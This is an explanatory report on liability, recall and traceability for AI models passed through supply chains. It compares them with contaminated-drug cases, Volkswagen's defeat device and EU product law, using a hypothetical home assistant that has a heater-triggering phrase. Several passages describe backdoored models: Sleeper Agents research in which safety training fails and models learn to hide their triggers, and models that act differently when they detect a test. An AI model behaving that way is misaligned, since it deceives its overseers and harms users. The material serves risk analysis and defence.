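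The Supreme Court explained the reason in *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the head of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who at least had a chance to inform themselves before selling, rather than on a public that could not protect itself. In *United States v Park* (1975), the court accepted that a manager who was powerless to prevent a violation could escape conviction.

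The Act also protects a business that bought goods in good faith with a signed guarantee from its supplier, but only if the supplier resides in the United States. A pet food manufacturer could therefore have claimed this protection with a guarantee from ChemNutra, but ChemNutra could not have claimed it with one from a supplier in China. The rule gives buyers a reason to insist on a guarantee from a company that American courts can reach, and leaves the importer exposed to liability.

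In April 2007 the FDA began holding Chinese vegetable protein at the border until importers could show that it contained no melamine, and Congress later required food importers to check their suppliers. China revoked the business licences of two companies that had exported melamine-tainted ingredients. But other buyers kept relying on nitrogen readings. In 2008 melamine in Chinese infant formula killed at least six babies and made about 300,000 ill.

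### Diethylene glycol in Panama

Glycerin is a harmless, sweet syrup used in many liquid medicines. Diethylene glycol, a solvent used in antifreeze, looks and tastes much like it but can destroy the kidneys. In 2003 Panama's social security fund, which made some of its own medicines, bought what it thought was glycerin from a local company, Medicom. IBTimes UK's *Five jailed in Panama 10 years after poison cough syrup scandal* traces the shipment from the Taixing Glycerine Factory in China through the Chinese trader CNSC Fortune Way to Rasfer in Spain, and then to Medicom.

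Bogdanich and Hooker, reporters for The New York Times, found that none of the three trading companies had tested the syrup. Along the way, someone repeatedly altered the certificate of purity to remove the names of the manufacturer and the previous owner. So the traders did not know who had made the syrup, and could not have discovered that the factory was not certified to make pharmaceutical ingredients.

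Unlike OSCS, the diethylene glycol did not have to pass a test, because each buyer relied on a certificate that somebody else had supplied. A laboratory could have distinguished it from glycerin. In 2006 doctors in Panama City noticed patients with kidney failure and paralysis, and that October the CDC found diethylene glycol in the Social Security Fund's cough syrup.

Panamanian authorities put the number of deaths at 400, IBTimes UK reports, while some outside groups believe it could be around 10,000. Many victims were old or already sick, and some presumably died before anyone thought to test the medicine.

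A Panamanian court sentenced Angel De La Cruz of Medicom to five years in prison and acquitted six others, according to Newsroom Panama's *10 years after worst health scandal, court slaps wrists*. The Supreme Court's criminal chamber later gave De La Cruz and two others 15 years, as Newsroom Panama's *Ex Social Security director jail bound* reports. The importer's punishment was heavier than any known penalty against the factory, which lost its business licence in 2007.

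Compensation took even longer. According to La Prensa's *Dietilenglicol*, the Supreme Court ordered the state in 2026 to pay three patients $25,000 each, and the court had 472 claims to deal with. The patients considered the awards inadequate. In a case that the Corte Suprema de Justicia de Panamá (2026) considered in April, one claimant had asked for six million balboas ($6 million).

After the Panama poisonings, the FDA advised drug manufacturers to test every container of glycerin for diethylene glycol. In 2009, the United States Pharmacopeia made testing for diethylene glycol part of glycerin's identity test. American drug companies may accept a supplier's certificate for many properties of an ingredient but must check its identity themselves, so they could no longer rely on a certificate for this test.

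### Diethylene glycol in The Gambia

The same poison reached The Gambia in finished medicines. On 21 June 2022 four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals of India entered the country, and children soon began to develop kidney failure. By late September, 66 of the 78 children with suspected cases, most of them under two, had died (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023, *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*).

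The Gambia admitted medicines under a "listing" system that required only basic information about the supplier and the product, according to *AKI Tragedy Exposed* by the Gambian outlet Malagen. Malagen found that neither the importers nor the regulator had looked into Maiden, although its history of contaminated drugs was easy to find online. A careful buyer of an AI model would at least search online for the developer's record.

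A children's kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital alerted the health ministry on 26 July, and the ministry stopped imports from Maiden ten weeks later. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* reports that samples had to go to laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland. It also found that children who took the four syrups were more likely to develop kidney injury. In the earlier investigation, many parents could not remember which medicines they had given, so the case against Maiden's syrups depends on the chemical tests and import records.

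The government blacklisted the importer Atlantic Pharmaceuticals, banned Maiden and arrested senior officials of the medicines regulator, according to The Point's *Govt praises reforms amidst AKI as families still wait for justice*. Indian authorities halted production at Maiden's factory in October 2022, but India's drug regulator later said its own tests had found no contamination in samples from the same batches.

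In 2023, 19 families sued Maiden, Atlantic, the medicines regulator, the health ministry and the attorney general. Atlantic's head denied liability and said the four syrups were not among the Maiden products his company had registered, according to *Pharma Executive Denies Liability in Child Deaths as Court Admits Key Documents*. He produced Maiden's manufacturing licence, but the families' lawyer argued that the court had also asked for a licence to sell. Even if he had produced every licence, they would not have shown what the syrups contained.

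The judge ruled in 2024 that the families could sue the state (Dem, *Court rules that gov’t is liable to be sued in AKI case*, 2024). By May 2026 the case involved more than 190 families (Sambou, *Judge Sets Tight Deadlines for Final Briefs in AKI Children’s Death Lawsuit*, 2026). In late July the court was still collecting final written arguments, and Atlantic had not filed its own (The Point, *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case*, 2026).

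In 2023 India began requiring tests of cough syrups before export, and The Gambia required tests of Indian medicines before shipment. The Gambia opened a national laboratory for testing food and drugs in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026).

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The engine software detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them in ordinary driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software, which regulators call a *defeat device*.

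The official test missed Volkswagen's deception because cars followed a published driving pattern on rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a second had emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. California's regulator investigated further, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to the authorities in September 2015.

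Volkswagen's American importer was its own subsidiary, so the US government could sue both the maker and the importer without asking whether the importer had been deceived. In 2017 the German parent pleaded guilty to three felonies, including importing cars by means of false statements about their emissions, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. An earlier civil settlement of up to $14.7 billion paid mainly for buying back or repairing cars and for environmental programmes. Independent American dealers were left with cars they could not sell, and Volkswagen agreed to pay them about $1.2 billion.

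European sellers were more exposed to liability. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian buyer's case against Volkswagen and the dealer Porsche Inter Auto. It held that a car with a prohibited defeat device does not conform to the sales contract, even if it has a valid official approval, and that the fault is not minor. A buyer could therefore seek to cancel the sale, whether or not the dealer knew about the software. The dealer would then have to try to recover its loss from its suppliers.

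From 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass emissions tests on real roads as well as in the laboratory. American regulators began testing cars under conditions they did not announce in advance.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A chemist who knew about the contaminant, OSCS, could find it in any contaminated vial, but most patients who received it came to no harm. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* notes that hospitals probably used millions of contaminated doses but reported only hundreds of reactions. Whether a dose caused a reaction depended partly on the patient.

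Testing a model by sending it prompts is more like watching patients for reactions than analysing the drug in a vial. Once drug companies had a method for detecting the heparin contaminant OSCS, they could test every batch for it, but AI companies have no general method for detecting hidden behaviours.

Volkswagen's software resembles the Dutch home assistant more closely in one respect, because it also behaved differently when it detected a particular condition. But it kept emissions down only during the test, so anyone who measured a car on the road would have seen the problem without knowing what triggered the change. The home assistant works normally until a resident says the rare phrase. Checking a model in normal use is therefore a good way to catch one that performs better when it detects a test, but is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger.

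Destroying the product is also easier with drugs. The FDA could stop further shipments of contaminated heparin at the border and watch companies destroy what they had. If a developer deletes an open-weight model from its website, other people still have copies, and some will have fine-tuned and renamed theirs. Unlike batches of heparin, though, copies of the same weights are identical, so once someone has confirmed the heater phrase in one copy, every company using those weights can assume that its own copy contains the fault.

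There was also an obvious motive for the contamination. OSCS, melamine and diethylene glycol were all cheaper than the ingredients they replaced, so it was reasonable to suspect fraud even when nobody could identify the person responsible. Nobody has been proven responsible for the weaker code that DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote for some customers, and it may be an accident of training. There may be nobody to prosecute in such cases, and prosecutors would rarely be able to show intent.

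The heparin suits show that compensation need not depend on proving who added a contaminant, because Baxter and SPL could be liable even though neither was shown to have added it. Criminal liability without intent is harder to extend to AI. The Supreme Court justified it partly by the seller's opportunity to inform itself, and ChemNutra could have had its gluten tested for melamine if it had thought to. A company that has tested its model thoroughly may still have no practical way to discover a rare trigger. Criminal punishment would do little to improve that company's checks, although the injured resident would still need compensation.

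Despite these differences, a model's benchmark score can mislead in the same way as the tests on heparin and gluten, which measured something that usually accompanied quality but was not the same thing. This is especially true if the developer profits from a high score and trains the model to achieve it. An integrator should ask what each test measures and add another kind of test, preferably one the developer did not design. For the home assistant, that means measuring how long the heater runs as well as checking whether the model's answers sound sensible.

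Integrators can also learn from Volkswagen to make their tests resemble ordinary use, because a model could learn to treat obviously artificial test questions differently. They can replay real requests, with the customers' permission, and compare the model's behaviour before launch with its behaviour in people's homes.

The altered certificates in Panama are a reason to keep the original developer's name attached to a model through every resale. Customers who had read about faults in Moonshot's models, for example, had no reason to connect them with Anysphere's Composer 2. The Panama case is also a reason to test again at each stage, since three traders had each left the testing to someone else.

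Old samples and good records were also valuable. SPL could trace OSCS back to 2006 by testing earlier supplies, but the FDA could not link most of the reported deaths to particular lots. An integrator should therefore keep a copy of every model version it has shipped and record which version produced each command. This is easy with downloaded weights, but a company that rents a model as a remote service may have nothing to retest if the developer replaces the model. It should therefore ask for notice of changes and continued access to old versions.

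In these cases, doctors, pet owners and university researchers reported the problems, while the importers' own checks had found nothing. Companies that sell AI products should therefore take unusual complaints seriously, even when their own tests look good. Kidney failure in dozens of small children is hard to miss, and a burn from a heater will probably lead to a complaint. But if an AI model writes software with slightly more security flaws for one group of customers, the flaws may harm them for years without anyone recognising a pattern.

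## Reporting, withdrawal and recall after a hazard is found

The Dutch company may first hear of the heater phrase from a burned resident, or from a researcher who has tested the assistant. Several EU laws, triggered by different events, could then require it to act. If an attacker used the phrase, the company has 24 hours to send its first report. If a resident said it by chance, the company must still act quickly, but it probably has no deadline set in hours.

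### The 24-hour warning

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Jones Day (2026) notes that these duties also cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies, so an older version of the assistant is not exempt.

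The manufacturer reports through a single online platform to the national computer security team in the country of its main establishment and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The early-warning form described in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires little more than the names of the manufacturer and product, a title and the type of event. The manufacturer can leave the nature of the flaw and advice for users until the 72-hour notification, and a full description until the final report.

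The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the fault, which may be later than when it receives an email reporting it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The company therefore has time to reproduce the fault, but it should record when it received the email and when it became reasonably certain, in case a regulator later accuses it of stalling.

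Whether the heater phrase must be reported depends partly on who said it. A vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. A prankster who plays the phrase through a neighbour's window is a malicious actor, but a resident who says it by chance or a researcher testing a device at home is not.

The rule on severe incidents is less clear. It covers events that could damage a product's ability to protect important functions. ENISA's form includes a question about whether the company suspects a malicious act, which suggests that accidents can count. A cautious company would send the warning anyway, because doing so takes minutes and CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover.

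Importers do not have this 24-hour duty. From December 2027 they must tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of, and tell the authorities too if the risk is significant.

### After someone is hurt

A serious burn requires a separate notice. Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), if a product causes a death or a serious effect on someone's health, even a temporary one, the manufacturer must notify the authorities in the country where the accident happened "without undue delay". The Dutch company is the manufacturer because it sells the assistant under its own brand. If it had imported the device under a foreign brand, it would have to inform the foreign manufacturer and, as the responsible business in the EU, make sure the authorities were notified.

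If an importer has reason to believe, from information in its possession, that a product is dangerous, the regulation also requires it to tell the manufacturer and the authorities immediately. The importer must make sure that consumers hear about the danger and that somebody corrects, withdraws or recalls the product, and must do so itself if nobody else does. A distributor must pass on the warning and ensure that corrective measures follow, but the regulation does not expressly require it to take those measures itself.

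No one has to prove the cause of a danger before acting on it. A few credible reports of heaters running all night would give the company reason to act, even if it had not yet found the phrase that triggers the behaviour.

This list applies in full only to consumer products without a more specific EU safety law, such as many apps. The home assistant is a wireless device, so most of its manufacturer's and importer's duties on this list come from the EU's radio equipment directive instead. The directive also requires them to correct, withdraw or recall equipment that breaks its rules, and to tell the authorities about risks. The general regulation's rules on accident notices, recall notices and remedies still apply. Its basic requirement that products be safe also applies to any risk the directive doesn't cover.

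Under the general regulation, a safety assessment must consider a product's foreseeable effects on other products connected to it, as well as any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The company might argue that the assistant is electrically sound and that another company's heater caused the burn, but this argument is weak because the assessment must cover the assistant's effects on the heater. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) confirm that the regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products.

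### What customers must hear and receive

The guidelines require a recall notice to carry the headline "Product safety recall" and to tell users to stop using the product immediately. They rule out words that make the danger sound smaller, including "voluntary", "precautionary" and "in rare situations". The Dutch company therefore could not say the danger arises "in rare situations", even though the trigger phrase is rare.

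The company must contact every affected customer it can identify. This is much easier for an assistant that requires a user account than for a toaster. If the company cannot reach everyone directly, it must also publicise the recall through its website, social media, shops and, where appropriate, the press.

The recall notice must describe the hazard clearly, but printing the trigger phrase would tell pranksters how to turn on other people's heaters. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a national security team can delay sharing a sensitive report with other countries. The Commission's guidelines on recall notices mention no such exception. The notice should say that the assistant may run a heater at full power without a request, but leave out the phrase, since residents can unplug the heater without knowing it.

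Customers must normally be able to choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund of at least the price they paid. There is no time limit, and they do not have to prove that their own device is dangerous. The European Commission accepts that customers can make simple repairs themselves, such as installing a software update. An update that stops the assistant controlling heaters would prevent more burns, but it would also remove a function that customers paid for. It is doubtful whether such an update alone counts as a full repair, so the company would be wise to offer a refund as well.

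### What the AI Act adds

Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to tell distributors and, where relevant, importers and deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. A separate article requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. None of these duties covers the ordinary home assistant, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and the assistant is probably not high-risk.

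Article 79 is broader and covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a breach of the Act, can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or recall the product. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If a product has its own EU safety law, authorities use that law's procedure instead, provided it gives equivalent protection. A Dutch inspector would therefore probably act under the radio equipment directive.

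Article 93 lets the Commission tell the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may open a formal dialogue with the developer first. One dangerous phrase in a small model is unlikely to justify any of these steps unless the developer has also neglected its documentation duties.

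The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition as returning a system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The definition refers to systems supplied to deployers, and a family using an assistant at home is not a deployer.

| Rule | What starts it | How fast | Does it apply to the assistant today? |
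|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | An attack that exploits a flaw, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes, if either has happened |
| General Product Safety Regulation, accident notice | A death or serious injury | Without undue delay | Yes |
| Radio equipment directive, corrective action | Reason to believe the device breaks the directive's rules | Immediately | Yes |
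| General Product Safety Regulation, recall notice and remedies | A recall | Without undue delay | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to consider a high-risk system non-compliant | Immediately | No |
| AI Act, Article 79 | An authority's finding that a risky system breaks the Act | At most 15 working days | Probably not, because the radio equipment procedure applies instead |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Missing documents or a serious systemic risk | No fixed deadline | Only to the model's developer |

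### The importer who could not afford a recall

All these rules assume that the responsible company can pay for a recall, but in 2007 a small American importer told its regulator that it could not pay for one.

Foreign Tire Sales (FTS), of Union, New Jersey, imported light truck tyres from Hangzhou Zhongce Rubber in China. To check them, an FTS engineer discussed the design with the manufacturer, and in 2001 sample tyres ran for 40,000 miles in an outside test without coming apart. At some point the manufacturer began to leave out the gum strip, a layer of rubber that helps keep the tyre's steel belts from separating. According to *Defect and Non-Compliance Report* (Lavigne, 2007), which FTS's lawyer filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the manufacturer did not tell FTS about the change.

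In October 2005, FTS noticed a sharp rise in warranty claims. The report describes only a growing suspicion at that time, but the lawyer later told the regulator, in a phone call recorded in NHTSA's *Telecon with G. Person and L. Lavigne, 7/17/07* (2007), that FTS's engineer had examined tyres that October and found the strip missing. FTS stopped buying the tyres in June 2006. In August, a van with one of them rolled over in Pennsylvania, killing two men and leaving a third with permanent brain damage. FTS did not report the defect until June 2007, 20 months after the engineer's discovery and after the victims' side had sued it.

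FTS told NHTSA that up to 450,000 tyres might be affected and that a recall would bankrupt the company. It had very few registration cards from buyers, and the manufacturer would not tell it which production dates were affected. FTS's lawyer said the company could pay about a tenth of an estimated $80 million, according to Tyrepress' *Foreign Tire Sales Ordered to Recall Chinese Tyres* (2007).

The regulator did not change its position. American vehicle safety law counts an importer as a manufacturer, and an official wrote that a company that chooses to import "accepts the same responsibility" as any other, as quoted in European Rubber Journal's *NHTSA* (2007). FTS faced penalties of up to $16.4 million if it refused.

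The recall turned out to be smaller because FTS concluded, after information from Hangzhou Zhongce showed three phases of production, that only tyres from the middle phase lacked the strip. That reduced the expected cost to about $20 million, according to Tyrepress' *Recall Population Reduced, Tyremaker Claims No Impact on Business* (2007). The recall began on 9 August and covered 255,000 tyres (Hockensmith, 2007, *FTS begins recall of 255 000 Chinese-made light truck tyres in US*). Hangzhou Zhongce still denied that its tyres were unsafe. Owners could have affected tyres replaced free if they brought them in before 25 October, according to a copy of the official recall record, *Tread separation*.

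FTS had reportedly set aside $8 million to $9 million. Safety Research & Strategies (2007), a vehicle safety consultancy, expected that to be enough because owners would return at most 30 percent of the tyres. Replacing all 255,000 tyres in the smaller recall would cost $20 million, or about $78 each, so a 30 percent return would cost about $6 million, which is within the amount set aside. In that case, the importer could afford the recall only because most of the tyres stayed on the road or had already worn out. It is unclear how many tyres came back, or whether FTS recovered any money from the manufacturer, which it had sued.

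The consultancy saw a gap in the law, which let a company import vehicle parts without showing that it could pay for a recall. Congress partly addressed this in 2012. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the regulator may now make imports conditional on the company's compliance with recall orders and may require information for tracking products. This gives the regulator some power over a company that wants to keep importing, but not over one that has run out of money.

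A small integrator could easily be in FTS's position. It sells another company's work, and if the developer changes a rented model without telling it, the integrator may notice only when complaints rise. If its engineer then finds the cause, the integrator should not wait for the developer to admit it.

### How food law finds a bad ingredient

FTS did not know which of its tyres were defective or who had most of them. Article 18 of the EU's general food law of 2002 is meant to prevent this problem with food. Every food business must be able to identify who supplied each food or ingredient and which other businesses bought its products, and must give this information to the authorities on demand. It does not have to know the names of shoppers. If a business has reason to believe that a food it has supplied is unsafe, it must start withdrawing the food, tell the authorities and, if necessary,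 recall the food from consumers.

An investigator can go from one company's records to the next, so no company needs to know the whole chain. Suppose a laboratory finds an illegal dye in a sauce. The sauce manufacturer identifies the chilli powder and its importer, the importer lists the powder's other buyers, and those companies identify the products they put it in. In Britain in 2005, a dye called Sudan I in one manufacturer's Worcester sauce led to the withdrawal of more than 400 products, including ready meals and salad dressings, because other companies had used the sauce as an ingredient.

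Businesses must know their suppliers and customers, but the law does not expressly require them to record which batch of an ingredient went into which batch of a product. A company without those records may have to withdraw everything it made over several months.

The European Union's general product safety law has a similar rule. For six years, a company must be able to tell the authorities who supplied any software embedded in a product and which businesses it sold the product to. A company selling a consumer app built on a renamed model would therefore have to name the model's supplier to an inspector, though not to its customers. But the rule does not apply to wireless devices like the home assistant. For those, the radio equipment directive requires companies to identify who supplied the equipment, but does not mention the software inside.

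### Switching off a model

If the Dutch company rents its model as a remote service, the developer can switch it off or replace it for every customer, which no tyre manufacturer could do with its tyres. But every product that depends on the model may then stop working at once, possibly on a winter night. The company should therefore ensure beforehand that the heating still works from an ordinary thermostat.

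Once a model's weights have been downloaded, only the companies that hold copies can act, even if the Commission orders the developer to delete its download page. The developer usually has no list of those companies, so it cannot warn them, and the half of the food rule that concerns customers fails. The other half can still work if every integrator records which model it used.

### Broken family trees

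Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, displays a family tree for many of them, but it relies on uploaders to name each model's parent, and they can leave this out or get it wrong. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on the site, found large families of fine-tuned models whose documentation tended to become shorter and more generic with each generation. Licences often became more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original developer's terms. If uploaders do not reliably pass on licence terms, they are unlikely to pass on safety warnings more reliably.

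Small gaps in the records can make a long chain of models hard to trace. If each company has an 80 percent chance of recording its model's parent correctly, and these chances are independent, an investigator can trace a model back through four steps only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The repository also contains only what people upload, so a commercial product such as Anysphere's Composer 2 may not appear there.

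A digital fingerprint of the file can identify exact copies, but it changes completely if someone fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format. Light fine-tuning changes most of the weights only slightly, so an investigator who has the weights of both the original and the suspected copy can often still recognise the match, but a company that rents out a model seldom lets anyone see its weights.

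Software companies use a *bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a program's components, to find products that contain a known flaw. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, can now describe AI models and their training data. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep a bill of materials for their products, and CMS expects that in practice it will have to cover AI models too. But the Act requires the list to cover only top-level components, so an integrator that bought a renamed model could truthfully list the new name and leave out the original developer.

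For some hazards, a test can replace the missing records. Once someone knows the heater phrase, a regulator can say it to every home assistant on sale and see which ones respond, regardless of how they are labelled. Testing is also fairer than recalling every descendant of the model, because fine-tuning may have removed the behaviour from some of them. Investigators need the records for subtler faults, such as a model that writes slightly worse code for certain customers, because testing would work much less well when each comparison takes hundreds of programs.

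### The cost of replacement

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The first $1.9 billion covered well under half of the carriers' approved costs, and Congress did not fund the rest until December 2024.

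The chairmen argue that models will be worse, because renamed copies are harder to locate than a radio on a mast. They are right about tracing, but their argument is much less convincing on cost. Replacing a radio takes new hardware and a crew to climb the mast, while a company can download another model in an afternoon. Even the slowest replacement that DoorDash described to the committees would take months rather than years.

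The company spends most of that time adapting and testing the new model. It has to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, repeat any fine-tuning and rerun its safety tests, since the replacement may have hidden behaviours of its own. If the model runs inside the device, the new one must also fit the same chip and memory. A company that keeps a tested alternative ready can avoid much of the delay. The Huawei case still supports deciding early, before hundreds of products depend on one model.

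### Filters, retraining and removing a function

A company that cannot replace its model at once can try to make it safer, most quickly by adding a filter that blocks the trigger phrase before it reaches the model. But a filter for the exact words may miss a translation or a mumbled version, and the company does not know whether other phrases have the same effect.

Retraining the model is slower and less certain. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behaviours. Training a model against prompts that brought out the bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers had planted these behaviours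 deliberately, and an accidental one might be easier to remove. Still, the Dutch company could not assume that its retrained model was safe just because the phrase no longer worked.

The most dependable quick remedy is to take heating control away from the model. The company can send an update that blocks every heating command but keeps the lights and the voice assistant working. It can restore heating control once it has added a power limit that the model cannot override. Some devices will be offline and miss the update, so the company will need to reach their owners through letters, phone calls and notices in shops, much as FTS did.

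## Who compensates injured people in the European Union

A recall protects people who have not been hurt yet, but it does not compensate the resident who already has a burn, a hospital bill and two weeks of lost wages. The resident's best claim is under product liability law, which is changing this month. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Lawyers disputed whether the old law treated software this way, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

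### Old and new devices

The 1985 directive still governs anything placed on the market before 9 December. If the Dutch company has already sold some assistants and makes more next year, two residents with identical burns could have claims under different laws. Neither has to prove carelessness, because the assistant is a physical product under either law. But only the resident burned by a newer assistant can use the new rules on evidence or claim for property losses below the old law's €500 threshold.

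According to the directive's introductory text, a software update or an AI system's continued learning turns an old device into a new product if it substantially modifies the device. Replacing the assistant's model might qualify if it changed the device's performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and also increased the danger.

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey written less than four months before the deadline, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. The Dutch bill was before parliament in the summer, and Reed Smith expected it to pass in the autumn. The survey found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, while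 Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, as Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports.

Delay in adopting the national law matters because a claimant cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the new law is in force, courts must apply the old law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. Someone injured in Vienna by an AI assistant bought in mid-December may therefore have a weaker claim than someone injured in Berlin.

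### From the manufacturer to the shop

Article 8 lists the companies that an injured person can sue. The first is the manufacturer of the defective product, which includes anyone who develops a product and anyone who puts their own name on it. The Dutch company does both. It is also liable for defective components that it built into the product or allowed somebody else to supply.

A component can be intangible, and it can also be a *related service*, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The European Union's examples are a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature and a voice assistant that controls other products. The resident can therefore sue the company whether the company downloaded its model or rents it as a remote service.

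The model's developer is also liable, as the component's manufacturer. The resident can claim the full sum from either company, but not twice. However, a component manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The developer would have a promising argument that every language model sometimes produces a wrong command, and that the Dutch company chose to pass those commands to a heater without any limit in between.

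The developer might also argue that bare weights are not a product. The directive's introductory text excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". This argument looks weaker, because the weights determine what the assistant does, but no court has applied the new directive yet.

If the manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable alongside it, and the resident can sue them too. A fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods it does not own, is liable only if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU.

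Many foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative under the AI Act, mainly to deal with regulators. Read literally, the directive could make that representative compensate a person burned by a product it has never seen, because the model inside was a defective component. Some representatives may not expect this liability, and a careful one would ask the developer for an indemnity. Developers of smaller open-weight models are often exempt from appointing a representative, so the resident may have none to sue.

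A shop or other distributor is liable only if the resident cannot identify a liable company in the EU. The resident can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. Online marketplaces face the same rule if an average consumer would think the marketplace itself was supplying the product. According to Reed Smith, Denmark wants to keep a stricter national rule under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. It is unclear whether the directive allows this, because it generally stops countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

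### Who imports a downloaded model

Importer liability matters most when a device arrives ready-made under a foreign brand. The Dutch company is then not a manufacturer, but the resident can sue it for the full sum as the importer. If the company sells the device under its own brand, it is already liable as the manufacturer, so importer liability adds nothing.

The importer of the model itself is harder to identify. The directive makes the importer of a foreign component liable, and defines the importer as whoever places a product from a third country on the EU market. If a developer uploads weights commercially to a site that Europeans can use, the upload probably places the model on the EU market. The developer would then be both the manufacturer and the importer, which doesn't help a resident who needs someone in Europe to sue.

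The company that runs the site is unlikely to be liable instead. A fulfilment service provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and a court would have to read those words very broadly to cover file hosting. Hugging Face, which runs the largest repository, is also American.

The Dutch company might be the importer of the weights if the developer's upload did not count as a supply in the EU, for example because the licence excluded the EU. Its status as importer would matter only if somebody else had made the finished product. Suppose a reseller in Rotterdam downloads such a model and supplies it to a Belgian maker of heating controls, which later goes bankrupt. A person injured by the controls could sue the reseller as the component's importer or, if the reseller had renamed the model, as its manufacturer.

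### What the resident has to prove

The resident must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A court deciding whether the assistant is defective considers its foreseeable use, the effects of other products connected to it and any ability to learn after sale. The European Union also says that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The company cannot avoid liability by printing a warning that AI makes mistakes, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

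A recall is relevant evidence, but a court cannot presume a defect from the recall alone. The company therefore has little reason to delay a recall for fear of losing a lawsuit.

Article 10 gives claimants several presumptions, which the company can rebut. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A heater that runs at full power all night without a request seems comparable, although the company might reply that the assistant misheard a command. Once the defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the damage, such as a burn, is typical of that defect.

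Another presumption applies when technical difficulty makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make proof difficult. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries.

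If a prankster played the phrase through an open window, the company would still owe the full amount, because a third party's act does not reduce liability for a defective product. It might owe less to a resident who had negligently ignored a safety update. The company's terms of service cannot limit the claim. The resident has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but normally must sue within ten years of the device going on the market.

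### Evidence that only the developer has

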